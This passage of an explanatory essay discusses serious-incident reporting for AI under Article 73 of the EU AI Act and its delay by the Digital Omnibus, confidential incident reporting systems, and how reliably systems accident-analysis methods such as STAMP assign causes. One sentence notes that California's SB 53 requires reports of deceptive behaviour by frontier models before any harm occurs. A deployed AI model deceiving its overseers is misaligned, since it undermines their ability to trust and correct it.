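Mandatory reports could supply some of the missing evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, an incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report an infrastructure disruption within two days, a death within ten and anything else within 15.

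As adopted in 2024, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report an incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They therefore do not have to prove the cause before reporting, and the full investigation comes afterwards.

The European Commission reads "indirectly" broadly in its draft guidance. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft would make a provider report a wrong medical analysis even if it did harm only through a doctor's later decision. A provider could not avoid reporting by saying that a person had made the final choice. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the Commission consulted on the draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance among the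 guidelines the Commission planned to develop during 2026.

Most of these reports will not be filed for some time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), postponed the obligations for systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These obligations moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is elsewhere in the Act, but those sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so providers of these systems will probably have little to report under Article 73 before the new date. A separate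 duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

The low threshold makes sense for an early warning, but the reports alone will be a poor guide to attribution. Counting them will show how often AI was plausibly involved in serious harm, but will provide much less information about how often changing the AI would have prevented it. The definition also leaves out near misses, such as a dangerous recommendation that a doctor catches in time. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by requiring reports of some deceptive behaviour by frontier models before any harm occurs.

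Companies also have reasons to be careful about what they write. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied nine safety-critical US industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. People are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that can fine them. For this reason, American aviation has a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A similar system for AI might produce franker accounts of causes than reports to a regulator, although it would do less to hold anyone to account.

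### Whether a method needs agreement to be useful

Defenders of systems methods can reply that a method may improve safety despite low agreement if it leads investigators to examine managers, regulators and feedback channels they would otherwise have ignored. The Sewol comparison gives this some support, since the STAMP analyses produced recommendations across more levels of the system. The foreword to Stanton's 2022 report says that many of the British trial's recommendations "would not have come to light" without a systems approach. That is the view of the charity that commissioned the work and wanted a permanent investigation branch. However, the investigators did look widely, as about 60% of the factors they recorded in 37 crashes were above the level of the driver, vehicle and road.

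A systems method does not guarantee a wide search, however. In *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 73 published studies that used such methods and found more contributory factors at the lower levels of the systems than at the higher ones. Only six of the studies used STAMP-CAST, so the review offers little evidence about STAMP in particular. Stanton's inclusion of the police in his analysis of the Tempe crash also showed that a longer list of factors isn't always better.

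Several analysts can also combine their work. In Dallat and colleagues' test, individuals did poorly, but their pooled results matched the expert analysis well. Hulme and colleagues warn in their 2024 study that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. A false alarm before an accident may take up an engineer's afternoon with a harmless scenario, while one after an accident may lead to an operator losing their job or a company repairing the wrong part. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for hazard analysis, and for drawing up questions at the start of an investigation, than for deciding who or what caused a loss.

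For that decision, two analysts could work separately and compare their results before publishing. They may be able to trace a disagreement to a fact that neither had. In the Kenwood case, that fact could be the date the rule about contacting the safety director was written, which the school district could find on a document.
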